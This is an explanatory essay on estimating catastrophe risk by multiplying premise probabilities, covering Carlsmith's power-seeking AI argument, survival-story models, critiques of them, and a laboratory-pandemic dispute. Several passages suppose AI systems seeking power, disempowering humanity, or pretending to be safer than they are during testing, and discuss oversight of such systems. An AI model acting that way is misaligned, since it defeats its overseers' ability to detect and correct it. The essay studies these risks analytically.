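# Estimating catastrophe risk from chains of expert claims

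## What a chain estimate is and why catastrophes are estimated this way

A chain estimate is a probability for a conclusion, calculated by multiplying the probabilities of a series of premises. Each premise and its probability form a link. Researchers use the method mostly for disasters that have never happened, or have happened too rarely to estimate from past frequency, such as a pandemic started by a laboratory leak, a nuclear war, or a loss of control over AI systems. *An Analysis and Evaluation of Methods Currently Used to Quantify the Likelihood* (Beard, Rowe and Fox, 2020), a survey of how researchers quantify threats to civilisation or human survival, gives the example of Hellman, who estimated the chance of a nuclear war arising from a crisis like the 1962 Cuban missile crisis by multiplying the probabilities of four events in sequence. The alternative is a direct estimate, in which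 someone assigns a probability to the conclusion as a whole.

### Why nobody can look the number up

Most risks can be estimated by a simpler method than either. To estimate the chance that a house will burn down next year, an insurer counts houses and past fires. This method uses the frequentist notion of probability, in which a probability reflects how often something has happened in repeated observations. In the Bayesian, or subjective, notion, a probability measures how strongly a person believes that something will happen, and the person revises it as evidence comes in. Subjective probabilities are common in the study of existential risk. Of the 66 sources that Beard and colleagues reviewed, 45% relied at least partly on someone's opinion, including every source that discussed AI.

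Counting past events works for some catastrophes. Thomas, in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, gives the example of asteroid impacts, where geologists can date craters and measure their size. He contrasts these with catastrophes that would arise from new social or technological developments, for which there is little evidence. Human extinction has no past cases to count, and Carl Sagan remarked that apocalyptic claims cannot be verified by experiment more than once.

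A record with no catastrophes is also weaker evidence of safety than it looks. Suppose, as Beard and colleagues do, that asteroids of a certain size strike with a probability of 0.004 a year and that we have a hundred years of data. The chance of a century without a strike is then about 67% (0.996 multiplied by itself a hundred times), so an analyst could easily see no strikes in the data and wrongly conclude that they do not happen. Gordon Woo has proposed using near misses, such as asteroids of that size that pass close by, to correct for this. A catastrophe that ended all life could not appear in our own history at all, because nobody would be here to find it. How far that should change an estimate is disputed, as Thomas's title suggests.

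The problem is worse for a new technology. In *Dark Speculation*, Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025) argue that many risks from the most advanced AI have been neither observed nor anticipated by analysts. They call the tendency to infer future risks only from past experience the "Lucretius problem". A forum post, *Unprecedented Catastrophes Have Non-Canonical Probabilities*, goes further. It argues that when no past events can discriminate between rival models, the evidence only partly determines the probability, and the number an analyst reports reflects how the analyst divided up the problem rather than a fact about the world. That seems too strong when there is a record for parts of the path to catastrophe.

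Those cases are the main reason for splitting the question. There is no series of pandemics from gain-of-function research (experiments that give a virus new abilities) to count, but laboratory workers do catch infections and biosecurity does fail, and several analysts have built their estimates from those two events. Even where the parts have no record either, each may have its own experts. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) reports a formula from Wisakanto and colleagues that multiplies three probabilities: that an AI system has a dangerous capability, that someone misuses the capability if it exists, and that harm follows if someone misuses it. Mostly different people test AI systems, study criminals and defend the likely targets, and few of them could judge the combined probability.

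Splitting also lets people who disagree about the conclusion look for the premise they disagree on. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, Carlsmith (2021) gives this kind of productive disagreement as one of his main reasons for stating numbers at all. Touzet and colleagues add that a step-by-step estimate helps identify where in a scenario AI raises the danger most, and so where to put safeguards first. Seth Baum of the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute doubts that producing a number is always worth the effort. In *Quantifying the Probability of Existential Catastrophe*, he argues that the size of a risk arguably matters only when it affects a decision, and that decision-makers often care less about the number than about what they can learn from the underlying analysis.

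### The chain rule and an invented example

The arithmetic comes from a theorem of probability called the chain rule. For premises A1 to An:

P(A1 and A2 and ... and An) = P(A1) × P(A2 given A1) × ... × P(An given A1, A2, ..., An−1)

Every factor after the first is a conditional probability, which is the probability of a claim assuming that other specified claims are true. A marginal probability is the probability of a claim without assuming anything about the other links.

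Suppose we want the probability that, in the coming winter, a record storm strikes a dam, its spillway gates jam, and the flood warning fails to reach the town below. Out of 1,000 imagined winters, the storm comes in 100, so the first link in the chain is 0.10. The gates also jam in 25 of those 100 winters, so the second link is 0.25. The warning also fails in 10 of those 25, so the third is 0.40. The product, 0.10 × 0.25 × 0.40, is 0.01, which matches the 10 winters in 1,000 in which all three things go wrong.

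Now suppose the analyst uses ready-made figures. The gates also jam in 18 of the 900 winters without a record storm, so an engineer asked only how often the gates jam will answer 43 winters in 1,000. Another engineer reports, also correctly, that the warning system fails in 60 winters in 1,000.

| Link | Given the earlier links | Taken alone |
|---|---|---|
| A record storm strikes | 0.10 | 0.10 |
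| The gates jam | 0.25 | 0.043 |
| The warning fails | 0.40 | 0.06 |
| Product | 0.01 | about 0.00026 |

The marginal figures are all true, but their product is almost forty times too low because the links are dependent, meaning that the truth of one changes the probability of another. In this example, the storm brings down both the power line that works the gates and the masts that carry the warning. Dependence can also make a marginal figure too high. If the dam's owner posts extra crew whenever forecasters expect a storm, the gates may jam less often in storms than at other times. The chain rule holds in both cases, provided that each probability is conditional on the earlier links being true. When the links are independent, the two columns agree, and an analyst can safely multiply figures that experts gave for each claim alone.

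The rule works in any order. An analyst could start from the 43 winters with jammed gates, multiply by the share of them that also had a record storm (25 of 43), and get the same 25 winters. Putting causes first is convenient because an engineer can usually say something about how a storm affects a gate, while hardly anyone has considered how probable a storm is given a jammed gate.

### Chains of events and chains of argument

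The dam story is an event chain, in which each link is something that happens at some time, such as a fault occurring and then spreading. Touzet and colleagues define a risk scenario as a logically ordered chain of events from a hazard to a harm. Safety engineers use event trees to work forwards from an initiating event, and fault trees to work backwards from a failure to its causes, as they do for nuclear reactors. In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) give an illustrative event chain for AI, with a hazardous process followed by large-scale spread, failed intervention, a civilisation-scale catastrophe and a failure to recover. They attach no probabilities to it, but they insist that each transition needs its own empirical or theoretical argument, because evidence for one step does not automatically support the whole pathway. For example, good evidence that AI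 systems can cause serious harm is not evidence that intervention would fail or that humanity would be unable to recover.

In an argument chain the links are claims that must hold for a conclusion to follow, and they need not happen one after another. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, give a clean case. They ask how likely it is that a scientific risk assessment is sound, and they split the question into whether the background theory is adequate (T), whether the model built on it is adequate (M), and whether the calculations are correct (C):

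P(T, M, C) = P(T) × P(M given T) × P(C given M, T)

For the risk that an asteroid hits the earth, the theory might be Newtonian mechanics, the model would contain the positions, velocities and masses of the bodies, and the calculation would turn these into a probability of impact. Ord and colleagues then simplify the last factor to P(C), arguing that arithmetic can be right or wrong however good the theory is. They give a reason for independence at one specific link, which is much better than assuming it at every link.

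Many estimates combine claims about events with steps in an argument. Carlsmith's six premises about power-seeking AI begin with a technological forecast and end with a value judgement that humanity's permanent loss of power to AI systems would be an existential catastrophe. Past incidents may help estimate the probability of an event, but they cannot settle a value judgement. A reader with different values can assign the last premise a different probability without disputing any fact, and Carlsmith invites readers to substitute their own definition of existential catastrophe.

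### One author or a panel

Chain estimates also differ in who supplies the numbers. Carlsmith drew on several bodies of work but set every probability in his estimate himself. For the forecast of AI progress in his first premise, he used investigations at Open Philanthropy, the grant-making organisation where he worked, along with expert opinion and his own views. A single author can keep the meaning of each premise the same throughout. But the whole estimate then depends on one person's judgement, and Carlsmith says the people he talks to most about these issues are "heavily selected" for being worried about them.

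On a panel, several people each estimate every link in the chain. Readers can then see how much opinions differ on each link, though every panellist has to judge some matters outside their own field. Combining medians can also give inconsistent results. Beard and colleagues note that a group's median answers on whether superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) will arrive and whether it would cause extinction can, when combined, differ substantially from the group's median answer on extinction from superintelligence.

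Elicitation is a structured procedure for obtaining probabilities from experts. In the Delphi method, for example, panellists answer anonymously, read a summary of one another's reasons, and answer again. Pooling means combining several people's probabilities into one, for example by taking the median or by giving more weight to those who did well on test questions. A superforecaster is a person with a record of unusually accurate forecasts in scored tournaments. The Good Judgement Project coined the term for the best of its more than 2,000 participants. It found that they did markedly worse on questions more than 12 months ahead, which is a serious limit when a catastrophe may be decades away.

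### Where error enters

Error can enter a chain estimate inside a link, in the joining of links, or from outside the chain.

An error inside a link is a wrong probability for one premise. Lipsitch and Inglesby applied the same simple model as Fouchier to the same risk of a laboratory pandemic, but according to Beard and colleagues, their results differ by a factor of more than ten million. Since they shared the model, the gap must come from the inputs. Experts can also resist the question. When David Manheim asked infectious disease specialists about a natural disease that kills a billion people, they disputed that this could ever happen. When he pressed them for a fundamental reason why it was impossible, only one of them still said it was. Such answers matter because a probability of zero for any link makes the whole product zero.

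Errors in the joining arise when each number is right for its own question but the questions do not fit together. The dam engineers' marginal figures are an example. So is a chain in which one specialist means ten cases by "outbreak" and the next means ten thousand. Ord and colleagues describe how NASA lost a spacecraft on its way to Mars in 1999 because a piece of Lockheed Martin's control software used imperial units and the NASA software that received its output expected metric ones. They blame the division of one calculation's steps among people in different groups and countries. A chain estimate that draws on several fields has the same weakness.

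A chain estimate can still be wrong when every link is right and the links are combined correctly, because some errors come from outside the chain. One is an alternative route, a way for the catastrophe to happen even though one of the listed premises is false. For example, the dam might burst in a dry winter after an earthquake, so the 0.01 is a minimum for the risk of a flood. Carlsmith calls his own estimate a lower bound for this reason. Carpenter and colleagues' worry about unanticipated risks applies most strongly here, since no analyst can add a route that nobody has thought of. The other error is argument failure, the possibility that the reasoning behind an estimate is unsound, so that its number does not apply.

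## Writing the argument as a list of premises

A chain estimate begins as a list of premises, and the final number depends a good deal on how the analyst words them. The analyst makes four choices, ideally in this order: how to define and date the end state, how to word each premise so that someone could later judge it true or false, how to make each premise conditional on the earlier ones, and which alternative routes to the end state to list because the premises miss them. Carlsmith's report on power-seeking AI is a good example because its critics have objected to these choices as well as to his numbers.

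### The end state and the date

Carlsmith estimates the chance of an existential catastrophe. Following the philosopher Toby Ord, he means roughly an event that drastically reduces the value of the futures that human civilisation could realistically reach. The term is hard to define more precisely. If a catastrophe means that no good future remains possible, a permanent dictatorship would not count, because the dictator could always choose to do better, however unlikely that is. If it means a large drop in the expected value of the future, bad news would count, such as the discovery that the universe is much smaller than we thought.

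In *AI Survival Stories*, Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne (2025) chose a different end state. They ask whether humanity will "survive" AI. Failure includes extinction, a drastic fall in population over thousands of years, and a loss of autonomy that leaves people unable to make meaningful choices. It does not include a world where AI systems hold political control but leave people a good deal of freedom in their private lives. Carlsmith would probably count that world as a catastrophe, since humanity would have permanently lost its power. They also include destruction by terrorists who misuse AI, which he leaves out. Because the definitions differ, comparing the two percentages doesn't show who is more worried.

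The dates differ even more. Carlsmith chose 2070 because he and many of his readers can expect to live long enough to see whether the claims prove true. Cappelen and colleagues look a few thousand years ahead. Slow progress would be enough to keep powerful AI from arriving by 2070, but only a more or less permanent obstacle could keep it from arriving for several thousand years. Cappelen and colleagues point out that familiar doubts about AI progress, such as a shortage of human-written text for training, may apply more to the next few decades than to millennia. Without a date, nobody could ever show that a premise of the form "someone will build this" is false.

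### Carlsmith's six premises

The premises concern what Carlsmith calls APS (advanced, planning, strategically aware) systems. Such a system outperforms the best humans at some tasks that bring real power today, such as scientific research, military strategy or persuasion. It uses a model of the world to make and carry out plans in pursuit of objectives, and that model represents reasonably accurately what the system would gain from having power over humans.

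| Premise, by 2070 | Probability, given the earlier premises | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| 1. It becomes possible and financially feasible to build APS systems | 65% | 65% |
| 2. There are strong incentives to build and deploy them | 80% | 52% |
| 3. It is much harder to build APS systems that would not seek power in unintended ways than to build ones that would, but that still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 20.8% |
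| 4. Some deployed APS systems seek power in unintended and high-impact ways, say by causing more than $1 trillion of damage in total | 65% | 13.5% |
| 5. This power-seeking grows until it permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity | 40% | 5.4% |
| 6. The disempowerment is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

He gives a reason for each number. He expects planning and strategic awareness to be useful for many tasks that people want done, and his 20% doubt about premise 2 mostly reflects the possibility that collections of specialised programs will do those tasks instead. He found premise 3 the hardest. It is probably very hard to build a system that would never seek power on any possible input, but a deployed system only has to behave well on the inputs it receives. Developers may also catch many problems in testing, unless the system successfully pretends to be safer than it is.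 For premise 4, he expects smaller incidents to give warning first, and companies and governments to work hard to avoid a trillion-dollar mistake. He is pessimistic at premise 5 because the world has by then already let things go badly wrong, though a trillion dollars of damage is still far from the loss of all human power.

Some of these premises would be easier to judge than others. Premise 4 includes a figure in 2021 dollars, equal to about six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina and far below the roughly $16 trillion that Covid-19 cost the United States. But two people in 2070 could agree about every event of the previous fifty years and still disagree about whether one kind of system had been "much harder" to build than another. Carlsmith also uses "incentives" in a special sense. If people want tables and the only tables anyone can make are flammable, he counts that as an incentive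 to make flammable tables, even though every buyer would prefer a fireproof one. He accepts that the premises are too loose for a prediction market, but warns that overly precise wording can shrink the set of scenarios that fit.

Even a light rewording can change the claim. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) sets its own list of claims beside Carlsmith's and notes that the two are closely related but not identical. It replaces strategic awareness with situational awareness, which means that a system knows it is an AI and whether it is in training or in use. A system could know both without an accurate idea of what power over humans would do for it. The review also replaces "by 2070" with "the not-too-distant future", and its claim about power-seeking has no threshold of damage. Someone who gave 65% to Carlsmith's fourth premise could reasonably give 90% to the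 review's version.

### What the conditions do to the numbers

The appendix to Carlsmith's report shows how the conditions on a premise can affect its probability. It restates the argument as three premises: APS systems become feasible (65%), safe ones are much harder to build than dangerous but attractive ones (35%), and the dangerous ones disempower humanity on a catastrophic scale (20%). The second figure was 40% in the long version. It is lower here because the short version does not assume strong incentives to build APS systems, and without those incentives a dangerous system is less likely to look worth deploying.

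We can work out what he must think about that case. If x is the probability of the alignment premise in a world without strong incentives, then

0.80 × 0.40 + 0.20 × x = 0.35

which gives x = 0.15. So the same sentence has a probability of 40%, 35% or 15%, depending on what it supposes about incentives.

The three-premise version also helps check the six-premise one. Any scenario that satisfies all six premises also satisfies all three, so the product of the three probabilities should be at least as high as the product of the six. It is slightly lower, at 4.55% against 5.14%. Rounding each probability to the nearest 5% would explain the gap, which is far too small to matter for numbers that Carlsmith says readers should hold very lightly. An analyst can catch larger inconsistencies in the same way by writing a second, shorter list.

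When Carlsmith put low and high values into every premise, the product ranged from about 0.1% to about 40%. His central estimate of 5% moved between 1% and 10% depending on his mood and the considerations on his mind. In May 2022, he added a note to the report saying that his estimate had risen to more than 10%. He left the 2021 probabilities for the six premises in place, so their product no longer matches his overall estimate. Raising the first five probabilities to 74%, 91%, 46%, 74% and 46% would double the product to 10%, and few readers would notice any one of these changes. All these figures predate Carlsmith's move from Open Philanthropy to the AI company Anthropic, which he announced in November 2025.

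A reader can also change the probability of a single premise. Carlsmith did not argue for the 65% on premise 1 in the report, and he encouraged readers with other forecasts of AI progress to use their own. Someone who is certain that APS systems will be feasible by 2070 and accepts his other estimates gets a final probability of 7.9%.

### Alternative routes

The chain stops at the first false premise, and the estimate then counts the world as safe from this danger. With Carlsmith's numbers, the probability that it stops at premise 1 is 35%. It is 13% for premise 2, 31% for premise 3, 7% for premise 4, 8% for premise 5 and 0.3% for premise 6. Together these make up the 95% chance of avoiding catastrophe. Some of those worlds may not be safe, and a fuller estimate would include them:

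P(catastrophe) = P(all premises true) + the sum, over every premise, of P(the chain stops there) × P(catastrophe given that it stops there)

Carlsmith gives an example for each of the first three stops. Systems that lack one of the APS properties might seek power anyway. Someone might build an APS system out of scientific curiosity, without a strong incentive. Or someone might deploy a dangerous system by accident, even though nobody found it attractive to deploy. He adds one or two percentage points for all such cases and calls the adjustment "especially unprincipled". This averages out to a 1% to 2% chance of catastrophe in each world where the chain stops, which looks low for premise 3. That premise is false if safe systems are only somewhat harder to build than dangerous ones, and a careless company could then still deploy a dangerous one. If even one in twenty of the worlds where premise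 3 is false ended in catastrophe, they alone would add 1.6 percentage points.

He also leaves out scenarios that don't involve misaligned power-seeking. For example, AI systems might do exactly what they are told and give the wrong people too much power. The 5% is therefore an estimate for one kind of AI catastrophe, not for the total risk from AI.

Sienicki and Sienicki offer a way to look for missing routes, which is to start from the outcomes and divide them up. They distinguish three permanent ones. Humans may die out, civilisation may collapse beyond recovery, or humanity may lose all meaningful influence over its future. They then separate the paths that pass through a worldwide disaster from the paths that do not. The same division works for an estimate:

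P(permanent outcome) = P(disaster) × P(permanent outcome given the disaster) + P(permanent outcome without a prior disaster)

On a path without a disaster, people hand over more and more important decisions to AI systems, institutions come to depend on those systems, and eventually people can't realistically take the decisions back. They might be prosperous throughout. Sienicki and Sienicki stress that delegation alone does not prove this will happen, since humans may keep the right to decide and the means to replace the systems. Their second branch shows a gap in Carlsmith's list. If nothing ever causes a trillion dollars of damage, then on a strict reading premise 4 is false and the chain stops, even though humanity has permanently lost control. The three outcomes can also overlap, because civilisation may collapse before humanity goes extinct. An analyst who estimated the probability of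 each outcome separately and added them would count some futures twice.

### Does catastrophe or survival need more to go right?

Some critics think the list should set out what survival requires rather than what catastrophe requires. The Effective Altruism Forum's entry on *Conjunctive vs. disjunctive risk models* contrasts Carlsmith's model with one that Nate Soares, an AI safety researcher, set out in 2022. In Carlsmith's model, catastrophe requires all six conditions. In Soares's, any one of several conditions is enough for catastrophe, so we survive only if we avoid them all.

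The estimate depends heavily on whether catastrophe requires every condition or only one. If it requires four independent conditions, each with a probability of 50%, its probability is 6.25%. If any one of them is enough, its probability is 93.75%, because avoiding catastrophe requires all four to fail. Soares (2021), in *Comments on Carlsmith's "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*, put the three-premise version at about 77% and thought even that too low, partly because he expected some catastrophes to break one of the premises in surprising ways.

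Eli Lifland, a forecaster who reviewed the report, made a related objection with a comparison to board games. A good player thinks about which positions would make a win nearly certain and how to reach one. For AI, such a position would be one in which no one anywhere is going to deploy a system that takes power from humanity. Lifland thinks Carlsmith's premises lead readers to ask whether one system, or a few, will go wrong, and to forget how many developers there may be. If ten companies each independently had a 90% chance of deploying only safe systems, the chance that all ten did so would be about 35%.

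Carlsmith replied that the probability of reaching a good future is too broad a target, because it would also depend on human misuse of AI, merely mediocre futures and dangers unrelated to AI. Lifland accepted that those lie outside the project, but argued that even someone who cares only about avoiding obvious catastrophes has to know which situations are stable enough to prevent them.

Neither structure is right for every link. If no one can build APS systems before 2070, that alone prevents them from disempowering us before then. But if premise 3 fails because safe systems are fairly easy to build, every developer still has to take the trouble to build them safely, and keep doing so. The objection therefore applies most strongly to the 31% of probability that Carlsmith assigns to worlds where the chain stops at premise 3, and not at all to the 35% where it stops at premise 1. His appendix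 restates the argument in terms of survival, but only by subtracting each of the six probabilities from 100%. This may help with the feeling that high numbers are extreme, but it doesn't account for what else has to go right.

### Four ways to survive

Cappelen and colleagues start from survival and describe four stories in which humanity comes through. In a technical plateau, scientific barriers stop AI from becoming extremely powerful, but they would have to hold despite all the money and talent going into AI. In a cultural plateau, humanity bans the research. The whole world would need to agree to the ban, although every country and company would gain by breaking it. In the alignment story, extremely powerful systems exist but their goals keep them from destroying us. Alignment has to overcome competition for resources between humans and AI. In the oversight story, we can reliably detect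 and disable any system that has the goal of destroying us, but oversight has to become more and more reliable as the systems grow more powerful.

The risk is the probability that all four fail. It is again a chain, and each link supposes that the earlier stories have failed. The preprint of the paper explains this with a castaway whom either of two shipping companies might rescue. What matters about the second company is whether it would send a boat if the first did not. Cappelen and colleagues then work out the risk for several invented forecasters:

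| Forecaster | Technical plateau | Cultural plateau | Alignment | Oversight | Humanity destroyed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong optimist | 90% | 90% | 90% | 90% | 0.01% |
| Moderate optimist | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 6.25% |
| Alignment fan | 10% | 20% | 50% | 40% | 21.6% |
| Cultural plateau fan | 5% | 30% | 20% | 10% | 47.9% |
| Pessimist | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% | 65.6% |

These products are correct, but two of their other figures are wrong. For a forecaster who gives every story a 5% to 25% chance, they report a risk of roughly 24% to 81%. The lower end should be 32%, which is 0.75 to the fourth power (24% is the result for five stories). They also write that the strong optimist thinks survival is 6,561 times more likely than the pessimist does, but that is the ratio between the two forecasters' risks of destruction. Their chances of survival are 99.99% and 34%, a ratio of about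 three.

Cappelen and colleagues conclude that the risk is at least 5%, because anyone who puts it lower must hold "quite strong attitudes" about the survival stories. As an example, they suppose that the two plateaus together have an 80% chance of saving us. Alignment and oversight together then need at least a 75% chance to keep the risk below 5%. Divided evenly between those two stories, that is 50% each. If all four stories are given equal chances, about 53% each is enough to bring the risk below 5%. The 5% figure therefore depends on their arguments that several of the stories have less than an even chance of holding up for thousands of years, and doesn't follow from the structure alone.

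Starting from survival also doesn't answer Soares and Lifland's objection. Any one of the four stories in this model is enough to save us, so catastrophe still requires all four to fail. Starting from survival does change which answers seem moderate. People who don't want to commit themselves tend to say 50%, which gives a 6.25% chance of catastrophe with four links and would give 1.6% with Carlsmith's six.

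### When oversight depends on alignment

Grossi (2025), in *What are the odds?*, replied that a person who knows nothing about the four stories should not arrive at 6.25%. Some ways of overseeing powerful AI would use other AI systems as the overseers, and those work only if the overseers are aligned. Call these methods O1 and all others O2. Suppose oversight has a 50% chance of success, divided equally between O1 and O2. The last link supposes that alignment has failed, which rules out O1. That leaves oversight with a 25% chance of success and a 75% chance of failure:

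0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.75 = 9.375%

Grossi describes this as an increase of roughly 33%, but going from 6.25% to 9.375% is a 50% increase. He then adds a third kind of oversight, a ban on research into powerful AI. The last link is also conditional on any ban having failed, so two of the three kinds are excluded and the risk becomes 10.4%.

However, his assumptions are inconsistent. He divides oversight equally between O1 and O2, but he also assumes that O1 is certain to succeed if alignment does. Alignment has a 50% chance, so O1 must have a 50% chance too, not the 25% he gets by halving. If we keep that 50% and the equal division, O2 also has a 50% chance. The two then cover every possible case, which implies, absurdly, that oversight cannot fail and the risk is zero.

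Whether Grossi's correction applies also depends on which question a person was answering when they said 50%. Cappelen and colleagues ask how likely oversight is to work given that alignment has failed. A person who says 50% to that has already ruled out O1 and has nothing more to subtract. The correction applies to a person who thought about oversight in general, said 50%, and forgot the condition. People may well make that mistake, and Grossi's example is a useful warning against it.

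The size of the correction depends entirely on the principle of indifference, the rule that someone with no reason to favour any of several possibilities should give them equal probabilities. Grossi acknowledges in a footnote that the principle is controversial. Its results depend on how we divide up the possibilities. Suppose we list three kinds of oversight that need no aligned AI, such as human inspectors, physical isolation and emergency power cuts, alongside the one kind that does. Only a quarter of the 50% then disappears when alignment fails, and the risk is 7.8%. This estimate differs from the 9.4% and 10.4% only because the possibilities are divided differently. Even without the principle, if some methods of oversight need aligned AI, then oversight is less likely to work after alignment has failed than it seemed beforehand. To find out how much less, an analyst would have to ask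 people who design such methods.

Grossi makes another point that doesn't depend on this principle. He imagines that a frightening accident leads to an attempted ban and that funding for AI research dries up. Powerful AI still arrives, but more slowly and mostly by improving itself, and the failed ban has made oversight harder because the people who have to control the AI are using outdated methods. The condition "the ban fails" covers both this world and one where nobody tried a ban, but the probability of the next link may be very different in each. An analyst who thinks it is can split the condition in two.

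### The category for other stories

Cappelen and colleagues assume that nothing outside their four stories could save us, though they suggest that others might add a category for "other survival stories". Grossi argues that nobody could estimate the probability for this category, because by definition we do not know what it contains. If we give the category a 50% chance, the moderate optimist's risk falls from 6.25% to 3.125%. If we later learn that it contains four stories and we give each of those 50%, the risk is 0.39%. He concludes that the probability of doom probably has no definite value or range, and that we can state it only by assuming something about the unknown stories.

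The spread from 3.125% to 0.39% again comes from the principle of indifference, which hands 50% to each new story however far-fetched it may be. But the basic complaint is fair, since there is no record from which to estimate how often unforeseen things save us. That does not leave the category without any limits. Let s be the probability that some unlisted story saves humanity after the four listed ones have failed. The moderate optimist's risk is then

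6.25% × (1 − s)

Since s cannot be negative, the risk is at most 6.25% if the other numbers are right. Adding an unlisted way to survive can only lower an estimate of this kind, just as adding an unlisted route to catastrophe can only raise one like Carlsmith's. An analyst can also report how large s would have to be to change the conclusion. It would have to exceed 20% to bring the risk below 5%, and 84% to bring it below 1%. At 84%, unforeseen rescues would succeed that often in worlds where extremely powerful AI exists and both alignment and oversight have failed.

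## Finding an expert claim that answers each premise

The analyst needs a probability for each premise, and the obvious place to look is specialists' published work. Specialists usually produce their figures for some other purpose, so an accurate figure may still be unsuitable for the chain.

### Comparing a claim with a link

Take the second link of the dam example, the probability that the spillway gates jam in a winter with a record storm. Suppose an engineers' report puts the failure rate for gates of this kind at 0.5%. The analyst should first find out what the engineers counted. A failure in a routine test, with no flood pressing on the gate, is a different event from a jam in a flood. The engineers may also have used a wider definition, for example by recording a gate that opened slowly as a failure. The period differs too, because 0.5% is a rate per test and the link covers a whole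 winter. If the crew opens the gates twelve times in a winter and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one failure is

1 − 0.995^12 = 5.8%

The condition is the easiest part of a premise to overlook. Engineers would normally test gates in fair weather with the power on, but the link is conditional on a record storm. Experts on gates may know nothing about how storms bring down power lines, so they may not be the right people to ask for a correction.

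A figure that fails one of these comparisons is still useful if the analyst knows whether it is too high or too low. For example, a fair-weather failure rate is probably too low for a storm, so it can serve as a lower bound unless the owner posts extra crew. If the analyst doesn't know the direction of the error, they can add a link to the chain to cover the difference or ask a specialist the exact question.

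### Two estimates of a laboratory pandemic

In October 2014, the US government paused new funding for experiments that might make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more transmissible or more dangerous. *Biosafety, biosecurity, and bioethics* reports that the government lifted the pause in December 2017, after setting up a framework to oversee such work. *Moratorium on Research Intended To Create Novel Potential Pandemic Pathogens* (Lipsitch and Inglesby, 2014) supported the pause and gave an illustrative estimate of the danger from modified influenza viruses. Ron Fouchier, a virologist at Erasmus MC in Rotterdam whose laboratory did this research, disputed their numbers in a letter. Beard and colleagues put the disagreement at a factor of more than ten million.

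In Lipsitch and Inglesby's chain, a laboratory worker catches the virus, and the infection then spreads around the world. They estimated the probability of the first step from reports to the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) on "select agents", the dangerous pathogens and toxins that the US government regulates. Between 2004 and 2010, these reports included four infections in biosafety level 3 laboratories, the second-highest of four safety levels, over 2,044 laboratory-years of operation. That gives about 0.2% per laboratory-year. For the probability of global spread, they used a range of 5% to 60% from simple models. A more detailed simulation had given 10% to 20%.

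Fouchier, in *Studies on Influenza Virus Transmission between Ferrets*, started from the same reports and the same range of 5% to 60%. He then lowered the figures for both links to account for his laboratory's safety measures and the properties of the viruses. His figures are per person, so the table converts them to laboratory-years using the ten people who had access to the facility.

| Link | Lipsitch and Inglesby | Fouchier | Ratio |
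|---|---|---|---|
| A worker catches the virus, per laboratory-year | 0.2% (CDC reports) | 0.0001% (CDC reports, with five adjustments) | about 2,000 |
| The infection spreads worldwide | 5% to 60% (simple models) | 0.00025% to 0.003% (the same range, with three adjustments) | 20,000 |
| Pandemic, per laboratory-year | 0.01% to 0.1% | 2.5 to 30 in a trillion | about 40 million |

At the upper end of Fouchier's range, his laboratory would cause an infection that spreads once in 33 billion years. Since both sides start from the same figures, the whole gap comes from his adjustments, and we can list them:

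| Fouchier's adjustment | Divides the risk by | Where the number comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Ten people have access, not the average of 34 | 3.4 | His facility and the CDC reports |
| None of the four infections involved a virus | 4 | The CDC reports |
| Sealed cabinets, protective equipment, training, work in pairs | 10 | His assumption |
| Vaccination prevents infection | 2.9 | 65% effectiveness in healthy adults |
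| Antiviral drugs prevent infection | 5 | 80% effectiveness in published studies |
| Vaccinated and treated people shed less virus | 100 | His assumption, with supporting studies |
| Quarantine after a possible exposure | 100 | About 100 contacts in five days, cut to one or none |
| The virus has adapted to ferrets, not humans | 2 | His judgement, from weaker spread among ferrets |

The third, sixth, seventh and eighth rows rest mainly on Fouchier's judgement, and together they reduce the estimated risk by a factor of 200,000. The other four rows come from counts or measured effectiveness, and together they reduce it by a factor of about 200.

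### Which adjustments hold up

If the premise concerns Fouchier's laboratory, he is right that an average over hundreds of American laboratories needs some correction. Lipsitch and Inglesby, in *Reply to “Studies on Influenza Virus Transmission between Ferrets”*, accept that enhanced safety measures should be taken into account. They object to how he chose the sizes of the corrections, and most of their objections are about whether his evidence fits the premise.

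For example, Fouchier treated the absence of viral infections as a rate of less than one in 2,044 laboratory-years, but those years include laboratories that worked on bacteria and laboratories at other safety levels. The number of years at level 3 is not public. Lipsitch and Inglesby had used the same total, but only to get a lower bound, since dividing by too many years can only make a rate too low. Fouchier acknowledged the problem but still used the total to get an upper bound, which is invalid for the same reason.

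Even with the right total of laboratory-years, zero infections would not show that the rate is below one infection in that many years. If the true rate is r, the chance of seeing no infections in n laboratory-years is about e^(−rn). This is still 5% when rn equals 3, so a 95% confidence interval for the rate runs from zero to 3/n. For 2,044 laboratory-years, the upper limit is 0.15%, not far below the 0.2% that Fouchier wanted to replace. If only a quarter of those years belonged to level 3 virus laboratories, the upper limit would be 0.6%.

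The same arithmetic weakens his argument from experience. He notes that a decade of transmission studies had produced no recorded infections, and says elsewhere that just over a handful of laboratories did such work on bird flu. If six laboratories worked for ten years, each with a 0.2% chance of an infection per year, we would expect 0.12 infections and have an 89% chance of seeing none.

His corrections for vaccines and antiviral drugs count the protection twice. The workers in the CDC reports were often already vaccinated, or received prompt treatment after a suspected exposure, so the 0.2% is already largely a rate for protected people.

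Quarantine and treatment also help only if somebody notices the exposure. Lipsitch and Inglesby quote a review of laboratory infections that could find no direct cause for most of them. They also describe three incidents at the CDC in which staff sent dangerous material out of a high-containment laboratory, believing it to be harmless or not knowing that it contained a dangerous virus. Fouchier's precautions would not have protected the people who received it. We can see how much this matters by splitting the second link:

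P(spread) = P(noticed) × P(spread given noticed) + P(unnoticed) × P(spread given unnoticed)

Suppose nine in ten infections are noticed in time and have Fouchier's lowest probability of spreading, 0.00025%, while the tenth goes unnoticed and has the original probability of 5%. The overall probability is then about 0.5%, or 2,000 times his figure. Better quarantine would barely lower it, because nearly all the risk comes from the unnoticed infections. For infections that are noticed and treated early, Lipsitch and Inglesby think a vaccine and an antiviral drug together reduce infectiousness by a factor of five to eight, not 100.

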